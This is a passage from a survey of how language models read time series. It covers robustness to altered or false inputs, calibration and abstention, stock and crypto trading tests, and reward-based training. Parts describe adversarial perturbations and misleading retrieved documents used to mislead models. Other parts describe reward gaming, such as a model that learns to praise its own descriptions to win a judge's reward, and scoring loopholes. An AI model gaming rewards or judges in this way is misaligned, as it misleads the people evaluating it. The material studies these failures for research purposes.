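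The wrong times lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy on basketball by more than 10 points, but this doesn't prove that the model had been using the true times. After assigning the wrong times, the researchers sorted the plays again to keep the clock running forward. The new order put different plays on either side of the gap, so a model that used only the order would have been misled too.

The news questions depend much more on the times, but GLM-5.3-Flash's score of 12.5 percent without them exaggerates the effect. The model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing because it often ran out of space before choosing an option, and the researchers counted those cases as wrong.

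The true times also helped models answer from memory, although the prompt told them to use no outside information. In 46 percent of its attempts with true times, GLM-5.3-Flash chose an answer by recalling when a story had happened and matching it to a date on the list. With offsets, which contain no dates, this fell to 16 percent. The model then more often matched the tone of each story to the conflict scores, and its accuracy dropped to 40 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 got 43 percent right with no times at all, probably because it recalled some of the events. A correct answer in this task can therefore come from memory, without any use of the series.

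GLM-5.3-Flash scored 20 points lower on the news questions with wrong times. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 6 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. It may have relied on its memory rather than the list, but Huang and colleagues didn't analyze its reasoning.

GLM-5.3-Flash usually didn't object to the wrong times. The model that labeled its reasoning marked it as noticing the mismatch in 1 percent of basketball attempts and 36 percent of news attempts. These figures aren't comparable, because a basketball attempt counted only if the mismatch influenced the answer, while a news attempt counted if it clearly stated that the times or scores didn't fit. GLM-5.3-Flash also made such statements in 11 percent of news attempts with true times, so the wrong times account for only about 25 of the 36 points. The labels are rough too, since a second labeling model gave different labels to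 6 of 36 news attempts.

### Small changes to the numbers

The changes described so far are large enough for an attentive reader to spot. A series can also change slightly, through sensor error or because someone alters it to mislead the model. A reliable model should usually give the same answer after a small change, but if a rule applies only above 60 percent, moving from 59.9 to 60.1 percent should affect the answer.

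Most research on deliberate small changes to a series concerns forecasts. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked forecasting systems built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period. Without using the models' internal workings, they made a small random change to the input, observed how the forecast changed, and used this to decide whether to push the values up or down. In most of their comparisons, the resulting changes increased forecast errors more than random noise of the same size did.

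Each change was 2 percent of the dataset's average value, which is larger relative to normal variation in some series than in others. For the server log, it would be about 0.9, close to the usual difference between readings when there is no spike. For an exchange rate, 2 percent can be more than a normal day's movement.

Conventional forecasting models are vulnerable too. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), deliberate changes to the series typically raised their errors by a few percent. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested larger faults that break the structure of a series. Of the 21 models tested, three large models pretrained for forecasting were among the more accurate on clean data but had the largest increases in error.

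There is much less evidence on whether small changes to a series affect what language models write about it. *BEDTime* (2025) tested models on matching series with descriptions and found that accuracy stayed fairly stable with up to a quarter of the values missing, then dropped sharply when half were missing. Those gaps resembled accidental data loss, and no one seems to have tested whether a small change chosen to mislead a model can make it report a false trend or reverse a recommendation.

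### False statements about the series

A prompt can also contain a false description of the series, as in "The load has been climbing all day. Should we add capacity?" No study seems to have tested this directly by giving a model the same series with a true claim about its trend, a false claim and no claim. The first prompt in Ishikawa and colleagues' number-series experiment implied that a pattern existed but didn't describe one.

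The closest evidence comes from forecasting. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams et al., 2026) contains 279 tasks in which an AI agent searches a collection of documents for useful background, and a second system uses its findings to make a forecast. The collection includes five types of misleading or useless document. One type describes a past that contradicts the recorded numbers, such as a different trend, and predicts a future consistent with that false past. An agent could reject these documents by comparing them with the series, but they made up the largest share of the bad documents that the agents retrieved, even though all five types were about equally common in the collection.

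Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the forecasting systems, had an error of 0.341 with no documents and 0.253 with the correct background. With the findings of four of the five agents, its error rose to between 0.57 and 0.65. With those of the fifth, OpenAI's Codex, it was 0.336, slightly below its error with no documents. Tang and colleagues also found that filtering out the misleading material improved forecasts. These results combine all the types of bad document, so they don't show how much damage a false trend does alone. Another system, Aurora, had an error of about 0.48 whatever it received, including the correct background, because it made almost no use of text.

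Studies outside time series suggest the effect could be large. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models answered general questions they had previously got right. A false but relevant statement led them to the wrong answer it suggested in 75 percent of cases, and a true statement that didn't apply to the question did so in 29 percent. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) paired images with false text. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 repeated or agreed with the false claim in 92 percent of cases, but one version of Qwen3 did so in only 14 percent. A false claim about a trend may therefore mislead some models far more than others.

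## Confidence, abstention and recommended actions

People who can't check a model's reading of a time series often decide how far to trust it by how confident it sounds. But a model can sound confident about a trend that arose by chance. A mistake matters more when the answer is a recommendation, such as to buy a share or see a doctor.

### Four signs of confidence

Suppose a user gives a model the ten-hour server log and asks whether the load is rising. After some reasoning, the model writes "The load is clearly rising" and gives its confidence as 80 percent. The software running the model shows a probability of 99 percent for the word "rising." When the user asks the same question ten times, the model answers "rising" six times.

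The wording, the stated score, the token probability and the agreement across samples are all apparent signs of confidence, but they can differ widely. The token probability is so high here because the model has already written a rationale that points to a rise. It is p(y | R, X) in the earlier notation, the probability of the answer given both the series and that rationale. Repeated samples estimate p(y | X), which averages over the rationales the model might have written. Agreement across samples doesn't prove that the answer is right, because a model that misreads a series the same way every time will keep giving the same answer.

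*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of rationales with three internal estimates of confidence. The questions covered mathematics, science, law and other fields, but not time series. A model judge rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The internal estimates came from the model's hidden states, its token probabilities, and ten new continuations from the same point in the rationale.

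The models' wording was only somewhat more cautious on questions they usually got wrong. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, answered 87 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.75 across its steps. On a set of very hard expert questions, it answered 11 percent correctly, with a decisiveness of 0.55. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell from 63 to 6 percent and decisiveness from 0.83 to 0.68. These averages don't directly measure overconfidence in the final answer, because they cover every step, and many steps may be sound even when the answer is wrong.

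The internal estimates also differed on which model's wording better matched its internal confidence. The smaller model did better than QwQ-32B by the hidden-state and token measures, but QwQ-32B did slightly better by the sampling measure. The scales are also partly arbitrary. The researchers divided the token measure by 8 and capped the result to get a number from 0 to 1. Gani and colleagues also found that training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match between wording and internal confidence, and that prompts that help ordinary models express uncertainty mostly failed with reasoning models.

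### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70 percent of the days when the forecast is a 70 percent chance of rain.

Suppose a model classifies 100 series as normal or abnormal and states its confidence each time:

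| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The model is calibrated at 60 percent confidence and overconfident by 20 points at 90 percent. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level, is 8 points.

It takes a fair number of answers to show that a model is overconfident. If a model gave only ten answers at 90 percent confidence and got seven right, we couldn't rule out bad luck, because a calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7 percent of the time.

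Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. The model got 64 answers right in total, so it would have been perfectly calibrated if it had assigned 64 percent confidence to every answer, but the user could not have told its better answers from its worse ones. For some questions, though, a constant score is the best possible. A calibrated model predicting tosses of a fair coin, for example, has to assign 50 percent every time.

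Reinforcement learning can worsen a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI results showing that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models invent facts for two reasons, the first of which arises in initial training. A model that can't distinguish true statements from plausible false ones will produce some of the false ones. They prove that its error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify such statements. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

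Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know."

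Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3), and 9 at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose this scoring, but write that existing models may or may not behave as it would require.

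### When there may be no pattern

Saying "there is no pattern" in a time series is a claim that can be right or wrong, whereas "I can't tell" is an abstention. The earlier example of twelve coin tosses, eight of them heads, shows how this difference affects the argument.

Suppose a test contains two kinds of coin, fair ones and ones that land heads 70 percent of the time, and the model has to say which kind produced the series. Eight heads in twelve tosses are 1.9 times as likely with a biased coin as with a fair one. The best answer then depends on how common biased coins are in the test:

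| Biased coins in the test | Probability that this coin is biased | Best answer with no penalty | Best answer with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | Fair | Fair |
| 50% | 66% | Biased | I don't know |
| 90% | 95% | Biased | Biased |

Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to the middle row. The model should abstain if the penalty applies, but without it the model should report the bias, even though there is a one-in-three chance that the bias doesn't exist.

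In the bottom row, nearly every coin in the test is biased, so the model reports a bias with or without the penalty. Number puzzles are similar because they nearly always have a rule. A model trained on them could be well calibrated on puzzles but badly overconfident about share prices. Changing the scoring wouldn't fix that, but adding patternless series to the training data might.

The argument also explains less when the stated rule contradicts the numbers, as many of the rules in Ishikawa and colleagues' experiment did. A grader that checks such a rule will give it no credit, so guessing it has no advantage over abstaining. Kalai and colleagues attribute a similar error, miscounting the letters in a word, mainly to a model being poorly suited to the task. But they note that some benchmarks use language models as graders, which may occasionally accept a wrong answer that sounds right.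 The large effect of giving models permission to answer "random" fits the idea that they have learned to avoid abstaining, but that experiment didn't examine their training.

### Recommendations on 323 Chinese stocks

A model that says little may make few mistakes but still be unhelpful. In *E2A-Bench*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2026) try to measure both errors and unhelpfulness. They gave 20 models 30 trading days of prices and volumes for each of 323 stocks in China's HS300 index. Each model received the data for each stock three times (as text, as a chart and as both), for a total of 969 queries per model. Each response had to include an analysis, a rationale, a recommendation (buy, sell, hold or uncertain) and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

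No one can say which recommendation was correct from the chart alone, so the researchers didn't grade the models on later prices. Instead, a program calculated ten facts about each series:

- the order of the 5-, 10- and 20-day moving averages
- any recent crossing of the two shorter averages
- the latest volume compared with its 20-day average
- whether the price had broken out of its previous 20-day range
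- the slope of the 20-day trend
- volatility
- the price change over five days
- whether price and volume were moving in different directions
- the price's position within its recent range
- whether the latest price movement was speeding up or slowing down

Another program extracted claims from each response and compared them with these facts. The benchmark has four basic measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
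|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | The share of a response's checkable claims that the facts don't support |
| Reason-action conflict | Optimistic reasons followed by "sell," or pessimistic ones followed by "buy" |
| Overconfidence under weak evidence | "Buy" or "sell" with a confidence of 4 or 5 when the series has no strong signal |
| Directional coverage | The share of all responses that say "buy" or "sell" |

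A strong signal is, for example, a breakout, unusual volume or a steep trend. The combined score, which the researchers call net decision reliability, is:

coverage × (1 − unsupported claims) × (1 − conflict) × (1 − overconfidence)

The last three factors use only the "buy" and "sell" responses. Gemma-4-E2B, a small model from Google, had 6.4 percent coverage, and its other factors were 85.5, 98.4 and 95.2 percent. The product of all four is 5.1 percent.

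This table shows eight of the 20 models. The last column divides the combined score by coverage, so it reflects only the recommendations a model made.

| Percent | Coverage | Unsupported claims, all responses | Combined score | Score without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.5 | 53.1 | 32.1 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.9 | 47.9 | 25.0 | 46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.5 | 62.8 | 22.5 | 37 |
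| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 | 70.0 | 16.8 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.1 | 71.5 | 16.0 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.9 | 61.2 | 12.8 | 49 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 6.4 | 39.9 | 5.1 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.3 | 55.9 | 4.3 | 52 |

Gemma-4-E2B had the lowest rate of unsupported claims but came 19th out of 20 on the combined score because it rarely recommended buying or selling. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an older model with only 3 billion parameters, came first, although more than half of its claims were unsupported. If the score had left out coverage, which is how often a model recommends buying or selling, Gemma-4-E2B would have come first and Qwen2.5-VL-3B ninth. However, Gemma's figure is based on only about 62 recommendations.

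Larger models weren't consistently better. With charts alone, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a combined score of 24.1 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger version also made more unsupported claims (71 percent versus 57 percent). Stronger models have appeared since the tests.

### Verification and financial training

Wang and colleagues also had models check their claims against the correct facts. This sharply reduced unsupported claims in the chart-only tests, but it could also make models stop recommending "buy" or "sell," and the combined score fell on average. The researchers treat the withdrawn recommendations as a failure, though some withdrawals may have been right. A model that recommends buying because of a breakout should withdraw the advice on learning that there was no breakout, unless other evidence still supports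 it.

Three of the 20 models were financial versions of general models that the researchers also tested. Financial training raised the combined score by 1.5 points in one pair and lowered it by about 7 in the other two. But in all three pairs it greatly increased the number of "buy" recommendations for each "sell", from 1.41 to 6.10 in one pair, from 0.85 to 4.00 in another and from 1.84 to 7.73 in the third.

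The stocks and dates were identical within each pair, so the difference can't have come from the market. In 455 of 2,907 cases, a response that had been "hold," "uncertain" or unusable became "buy." The number of claims that the program could match to a fact also fell by 34 to 40 percent. The cause is unclear because much of the training data isn't public. The combined score wouldn't show a shift toward "buy" because it treats "buy" and "sell" alike.

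### When declining is the better answer

If share prices are close to a random walk, a model may be right not to predict their direction. The ten facts describe the past 30 days, and a model can state them all correctly and still have no good reason to expect the price to rise next. Because the combined score rewards coverage, it can reward a false pattern, in this case an unfounded forecast based on accurate observations.

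The definition of a strong signal doesn't prevent this. A price in the top or bottom fifth of its 20-day range counts as one, and a random walk without drift ends there about 47 percent of the time. Unusually high or low volume also counts, although it doesn't indicate a direction.

The scoring also has a loophole, because a response with no checkable claims counts as having no unsupported claims. A model that always wrote "The outlook is good, so buy" with a confidence of 3 would score 100 percent.

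Wang and colleagues state that their score doesn't measure profit, and they tested whether it matches human judgment. Two people rated how reliably 30 responses turned evidence into a recommendation. Their ratings correlated at 0.466 with the combined score and 0.453 with coverage alone. With only 30 responses, that difference is far too small to show that checking the claims brought the score closer to human judgment.

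Still, Gemma-4-E2B's caution isn't evidence of good judgment either. In one example, the price had broken out of its range and was rising by 0.73 percent a day, but the model recommended "hold." We can't tell whether it accounted for the possibility that such signals may not last or simply recommends "hold" in almost every case. All the series also end on the same date, so the test can't show whether a model recommends "hold" less often when markets are easier to predict.

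A better test could use artificial prices, half of them random walks without drift and half with a drift large enough to detect. A good model would recommend buying or selling mainly in the second group. The threshold for recommending a trade could be based on trading costs. A trade that will gain or lose 2 percent and costs 0.2 percent in fees is worth making only when the chance of a gain is above 55 percent. For the random walks the chance is 50 percent, so each trade loses 0.2 percent on average.

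### Trading with real money

Tests on past prices can overstate a language model's ability because the model may have memorized what happened, a problem that live trading avoids. Sury, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, describes research in which the best trading agents lost at least half of their performance once the test moved past the end of their training data.

In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies using only numerical market data. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* includes the full record of one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model bought bitcoin at $108,026 with a confidence of 0.72, citing "strong momentum." It planned to sell at $111,000 for a profit or at $106,361 to limit its loss. The exchange let the models trade with borrowed money, and Claude's position was worth about $67,000, more than six times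 the value of its account.

The prompt included the last ten prices, three minutes apart. The price rose six times and fell three times, and a fair coin gives at least six heads in nine tosses about 25 percent of the time. The model also cited several other indicators, but most of them are calculated from past prices too.

It is unclear what the 0.72 refers to. If it was the probability that the price would reach the higher level before the lower one, it was very optimistic, since a random walk without drift would do so only 36 percent of the time. The price did reach the target within 16 hours, but one success isn't enough to tell whether 72 or 36 percent was closer to the true probability.

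According to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, Qwen3 Max finished with a gain of $2,232 and DeepSeek with $489, while Claude lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and GPT-5 $6,267.

Before the contest ended, Nof1 reported that the models' stated confidence seemed unrelated to their performance. Qwen consistently stated the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and they finished first and last respectively. These results don't show that the models' confidence was justified, because there were only six models, they all traded in the same market, and the prompt tied the size of each position to the stated confidence. Checking calibration would require comparing the stated confidence for each trade with the trade's outcome.

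Halfway through the contest, both Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same cryptocurrencies and found that it did as well as the best model in about 10 percent of runs. That figure makes the result look more impressive than it was, because the best of six independent random traders would do that well 47 percent of the time. Ross found no sign that any of the models had done better than chance by the end of the contest.

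Results were also mixed in currency trading. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* reports six weeks of live trading by ten model families. Qwen was again among the most profitable, but DeepSeek had one of the larger losses.

Some confident decisions rested on a misreading. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest and told the models so, but several still read them as oldest to newest, which would have made a falling price look like a rising one. Listing the prices from oldest to newest fixed the problem.

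### A grade for ten years of heart data

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes giving an early version of ChatGPT's health feature data on 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked it to grade his heart health, and it gave him an F.

Fowler's doctor disagreed and said his risk of a heart attack was very low. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the assessment "baseless." After Fowler added his medical records, the grade rose to a D. When he repeated the question, the grade ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave grades from C to B−.

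Repeating the question revealed uncertainty that was not apparent from the first grade. The grades varied partly because ChatGPT sometimes left out Fowler's age and sex or his recent blood tests. OpenAI said that it couldn't reproduce such large swings and that the model might weigh data sources differently from one conversation to the next. Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots.

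Even consistent grades could have been wrong, because the measurements were doubtful. ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of how much oxygen Fowler's body could use during exercise, and independent researchers have found that such estimates are 13 percent too low on average. His resting heart rate readings also changed sharply whenever he got a new watch, probably because of the device, but ChatGPT treated them as a sign of his health.

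Both chatbots could abstain, since they declined to estimate when Fowler would die. But they graded his heart health despite carrying disclaimers that they couldn't replace a doctor. Fowler found ChatGPT more useful for narrower tasks, such as plotting his data or showing how his activity had changed after he had children.

This was one person's experience with an early version. OpenAI released the feature to US users in July 2026 and, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), drew on feedback from early testers. No one seems to have published a repeat of Fowler's test on the newer version. A careful answer to his question would have compared heart rates only between readings from the same watch, explained which measurements were unreliable, and declined to combine the measurements into a single grade.

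## Methods that make the reasoning more reliable

Developers have tried to prevent these failures by letting models run code, limiting what they read, changing what their training rewards, and removing the written reasoning steps. A method that fixes one kind of failure usually leaves others in place.

### Running code

A model that writes and runs a short program doesn't have to count positions or add up long lists itself. This removes some of the main causes of misread values, as long as the program is correct.

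*TimeSage-MT* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations about real data that range from simple summaries to final recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B each did the same 100 tasks with and without code. Code improved results on all five measures: numerical accuracy, factual accuracy, quality of analysis, quality of decisions and correctness of code.

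The overall scores exaggerate the benefit of using code, because a direct answer contains no code and always scores zero for code correctness. That measure makes up a quarter of the score on most tasks and a fifth on the hardest. With code, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 79 out of 100 for code correctness and 39 overall, so code correctness contributed roughly half of its overall score. The improvements on the other four measures are better evidence. Without code, models often made up numbers, and the errors carried through to their recommendations.

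Even with code, six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 35 to 40 on the full set of 240 tasks. Most of them scored well on code correctness but worse on recognizing basic properties of a series, such as seasonality, and on choosing the settings for an analysis.

A short invented example shows how correct code can still mislead. A help desk records how many requests are open at the end of each day:

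100, 103, 105, 101, 106, 107, 105, 109, 106, 108

A model reading the digits writes that the backlog peaked at 109 on day 6. When it uses code to find the largest value and its position, it correctly reports day 8. It then fits a straight line to test for a trend. The slope is 0.76 requests per day with a standard error of 0.21 (t = 3.7, p = 0.006), and the model reports a significant upward trend.

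The program has no bug, but it runs the wrong test. Each day's backlog is the previous day's plus new requests minus closed ones, so one bad day raises every later figure, as in the running total of coin tosses. Testing the nine daily changes instead gives an average of +0.89 with a standard error of 1.06, so t is 0.84 and the p-value is 43 percent. Choosing between the two tests requires knowledge of how a backlog builds up, which running either program doesn't provide.

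Ready-made analyses might prevent some of these mistakes. Kong and colleagues gave the models a library of 226 such analyses, which raised GPT-5.3-Codex's overall score from 39 to 45 but Qwen's only from 37 to 38. They also tried a fixed sequence of planning, running and checking. Compared with the library alone, the sequence made Qwen's numbers more accurate but its decisions worse, and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's scores on every measure.

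Code also helps less when a question calls for more than calculation. In *TIMETHINK* (Regmi, Pillai and colleagues, 2026), an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, used a Python interpreter to answer questions built from simple programs. It scored 84 percent on questions about a single fact and 67 to 72 percent on questions that combined several. On real-world questions about what had gone wrong, why, and how to fix it, it scored 26 percent, while the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model scored 36 percent without tools.

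In *TraceBench*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026) gave four AI agents simulated measurements of simple mechanical systems, such as a bouncing ball. The agents had to say whether a physical parameter had changed partway through and, if so, which one. They generally did worse when they had to submit one reusable script for all the series than when they submitted their answers directly. Perhaps it is hard to write a single script that captures the judgments an agent makes about individual series.

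Some questions can't be settled by any program. For example, the force that a ball at rest exerts on the ground depends on its mass multiplied by gravity, so doubling either has the same effect. Bendinelli and colleagues tried to filter out such ambiguous cases, but real data may contain them.

### Choosing what to read

A long series gives a model more values to compare and more chances to lose its place. In *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (Messica, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system called ARTIST tries to find the relevant parts first. One language model alternates between two roles:

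1. As the controller, it sees the question and the whole series, and picks a segment to examine.
2. As the reasoner, it sees the question and only the chosen segments, and writes a rationale and an answer.
3. As the controller again, it reads both and either adds another segment or accepts the answer.

In training, the reasoner is rewarded for giving a correct answer in the required format. The controller is rewarded mainly for how often the reasoner answers correctly in repeated attempts with the same segments. If six of eight attempts succeed, for example, this part of the controller's reward is 0.75.

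On six sets of questions, ARTIST was on average 6.46 percentage points more accurate than the strongest rival. The largest gains, up to 12.5 points, were on questions whose answers depended on a few particular segments. ARTIST typically used 30 to 70 percent of a series. Most of the improvement came from imitating example traces, which put the model 5.65 points ahead before reinforcement learning.

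The rewards don't depend on whether the segments are representative. In the help-desk series, the backlog rises from day 1 to day 3 and falls from day 3 to day 4. A controller that expected the answer "rising" could select only the first segment, and the reasoner would probably agree. The reasoner could describe that segment accurately even if the rise were due to chance. To judge whether it was, a reader would have to see the whole series and know that the controller had many other segments to choose from.

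### Tying statements to measurements

A rationale is easier to check if it refers to properties that software can measure. BrainCoT, a 329-million-parameter model of brain signals from Gui and colleagues, learned from the template rationales described earlier. These rationales give a level, such as "low" or "high", for measured properties like the share of power in the gamma frequency band.

After training, the model no longer receives the measurements and has to write the levels itself from the signal. A statement such as "gamma power is low" may therefore be wrong, but anyone with the recording can check it by recalculating the power.

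Gui and colleagues tested the model on 12 datasets that they had not used in training:

| Version | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Before training on rationales, answering directly | 57.6 |
| After training on rationales, answering directly | 62.9 |
| After training on rationales, reasoning first | 67.4 |
| After training on rationales, with scrambled reasoning | 60.7 |

Training on the rationales helped even when the model didn't write one, and writing one before answering added another 4.5 points. That second gain may be slightly inflated, because the last stage of training had taught the model to reason before answering.

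For the last row, the researchers replaced the properties and levels in the model's reasoning with random ones. This is a form of the corruption test for faithfulness, which is rarely used on time series. Accuracy fell below that of direct answers, so the model's answers depend on what it writes.

Accuracy doesn't measure how often the levels the model writes are correct, but a program could check by recalculating them. Even correct levels don't guarantee a valid inference. In one example, the model noted low gamma power and high beta power and correctly concluded that the person was in REM sleep. Experts look for high beta power as one sign of REM sleep, but the rationale doesn't show that these two levels are enough to rule out other stages.

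### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for anything a program can check, and the final answer is usually the easiest to check. Parker, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Time Series Analysis using Reinforcement Learning*, used such rewards to train COUNTS, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that can read numerical series. COUNTS makes 32 attempts at each question. Each attempt earns points for a correct answer or accurate forecast, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

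Reinforcement learning improved results on forecasting, classification and question answering. On forecasts that required background information, the percentage error was 61.7 after ordinary fine-tuning on those tasks and 54.5 after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 53.5 to 60.1 percent on 32 classification datasets that the model hadn't trained on, and from 60.0 to 66.5 percent on questions about heart recordings.

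These rewards don't directly discourage false reasons. In simplified form, training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the earlier freezer question, where the rule is to discard the contents if any reading is above −10:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "The highest reading was −9, so discard." | 1 | +0.5 |
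| "The highest reading was −6, so discard." | 1 | +0.5 |
| "No reading was above −10, so keep." | 0 | −0.5 |
| "The freezer recovered, so keep." | 0 | −0.5 |

The second attempt misreads the temperature, but training encourages it as much as the first. Training makes misreadings rarer only to the extent that they lead to wrong answers. When there are only two possible answers, a useless reason will often accompany the right one.

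A sample rationale in Parker and colleagues' paper calculates a heart rate of 214 beats per minute from a gap of 70 samples between beats, then describes abnormalities in several leads and chooses one of two diagnoses. The reward depends on the diagnosis, so if the gap were really 140 samples and the heart rate 107, the same diagnosis would still get the same reward.

Rewarding a model only for its answers can also make its reasoning vague. *KairosVL* found that a first round of reinforcement learning produced short, generic reasoning. According to the paper, the model was so poor at reading basic features that its detailed rationales were often less accurate than its vague ones. The researchers therefore added an earlier round of training on those features.

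TimeThink, the 8-billion-parameter model that Regmi and colleagues compared with the code-running one, also starts from basic features. A generator creates artificial series and questions whose answers it can calculate. To answer "Is the first half higher on average than the second?", for example, the model must calculate two averages and compare them. The model first learns to imitate worked solutions to some kinds of question. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, including on kinds of question it has seen no worked solutions for.

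| Score (percent) | Worked solutions only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Combined questions with worked solutions | 69.6 | 73.1 |
| Combined questions with rewards only | 53.2 | 73.3 |
| Kinds of question not used in training | 53.3 | 62.9 |
| Questions from real-world domains | 63.2 | 70.9 |

Some of the 20-point gain in the second row probably came from extra training. In a smaller test with 10,000 additional questions, fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts raised its score on these questions from 52.8 to 56.7 percent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 59.7 percent.

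The generator has all the intermediate facts, but the reward doesn't use them. In the help-desk series, the two halves average 103 and 107. A model that gave the averages as 95 and 120 would still receive the full reward for answering that the first half is not higher.

### Rewarding the steps

The obvious next step is to reward the reasons as well. The closest attempt is VeriTime, from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Reasoning via Process-Verifiable Thinking Data Synthesis and Scheduling*. It trains models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to reason in six steps and gives separate rewards for some of them. Apart from points for format and length, an attempt can earn 11:

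| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 5 |
| Correct preliminary answer | 2 |
| Correct answer after self-checking | 1 |
| Naming the relevant patterns | 2 |
| Identifying the task | 1 |

The reward for patterns seems to improve performance. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, the 3-billion-parameter model's performance on three kinds of question fell by an average of 18.94 percent. The model trained with the full method identified relevant patterns 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 45.0 percent for a version given only brief initial training.

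However, these "relevant patterns" come largely from rationales that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for questions it had answered correctly, and the researchers didn't recalculate them from the series. A pattern earns credit if its wording is close enough to one on the list, so a model can be rewarded for repeating DeepSeek-R1's mistakes. Two matches earn full marks for patterns, with no deduction for naming patterns that aren't there. Eight of the 11 points still depend on the right answer.

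*LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe charts well enough for a second language model to pick out the charted series from four lists of numbers. The three wrong series were real data of the same length with a similar mean, spread, minimum and maximum, so a vague description wouldn't be enough. The test was repeated with the correct series in each of the four positions, and the reward was proportional to how often the second model found it.

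Two other language models then tested the descriptions on new data, where guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time:

| Series correctly identified (percent) | *BEDTime* | *CaTS-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.0 | 75.1 |
| Imitating a 72-billion-parameter model | 57.0 | 76.0 |
| Rewards from a model judge | 54.4 | 69.4 |
| LineupRL | 70.9 | 88.6 |

The model judge failed partly because the trained model learned to praise its own descriptions. In one case, it wrote that its description captured "every detail of the chart" and that readers could recreate the chart exactly. Such claims don't help anyone find the right series, so LineupRL doesn't reward them.

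The choice of wrong series affects the quality of the descriptions. When Zhang and colleagues picked them at random, the second model found the right series more often during training, but the descriptions were worse. Stating the approximate level was often enough to earn the reward, so training did less to encourage descriptions of the shape.

LineupRL can still reward a description that contains a false statement. A description of the help-desk series that gave the correct starting value and the dip on day 4, but wrongly put the peak on day 6, could be enough to identify the series. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guarantee that every statement is correct.

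No one seems to have reported results for a reward that recalculates each numerical claim in a rationale and deducts points for false ones. A model could avoid the deductions by making hardly any numerical claims, so training would also need to discourage that, perhaps with LineupRL's reward for distinctive detail.

### Reasoning without words

Chen and colleagues blame many errors on describing a series in words, so they designed Lapras to avoid that step. Lapras trains one model in two roles. As the teacher, the model reads the series, the question and a written rationale before answering. As the student, it works without the rationale, producing six internal vectors in turn and feeding each one back in as if it were the next word before it answers.

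Training makes the student's internal state resemble the teacher's at the point where each begins its answer. It minimizes three quantities together:

total loss = student's answer loss + λ · mismatch + teacher's loss

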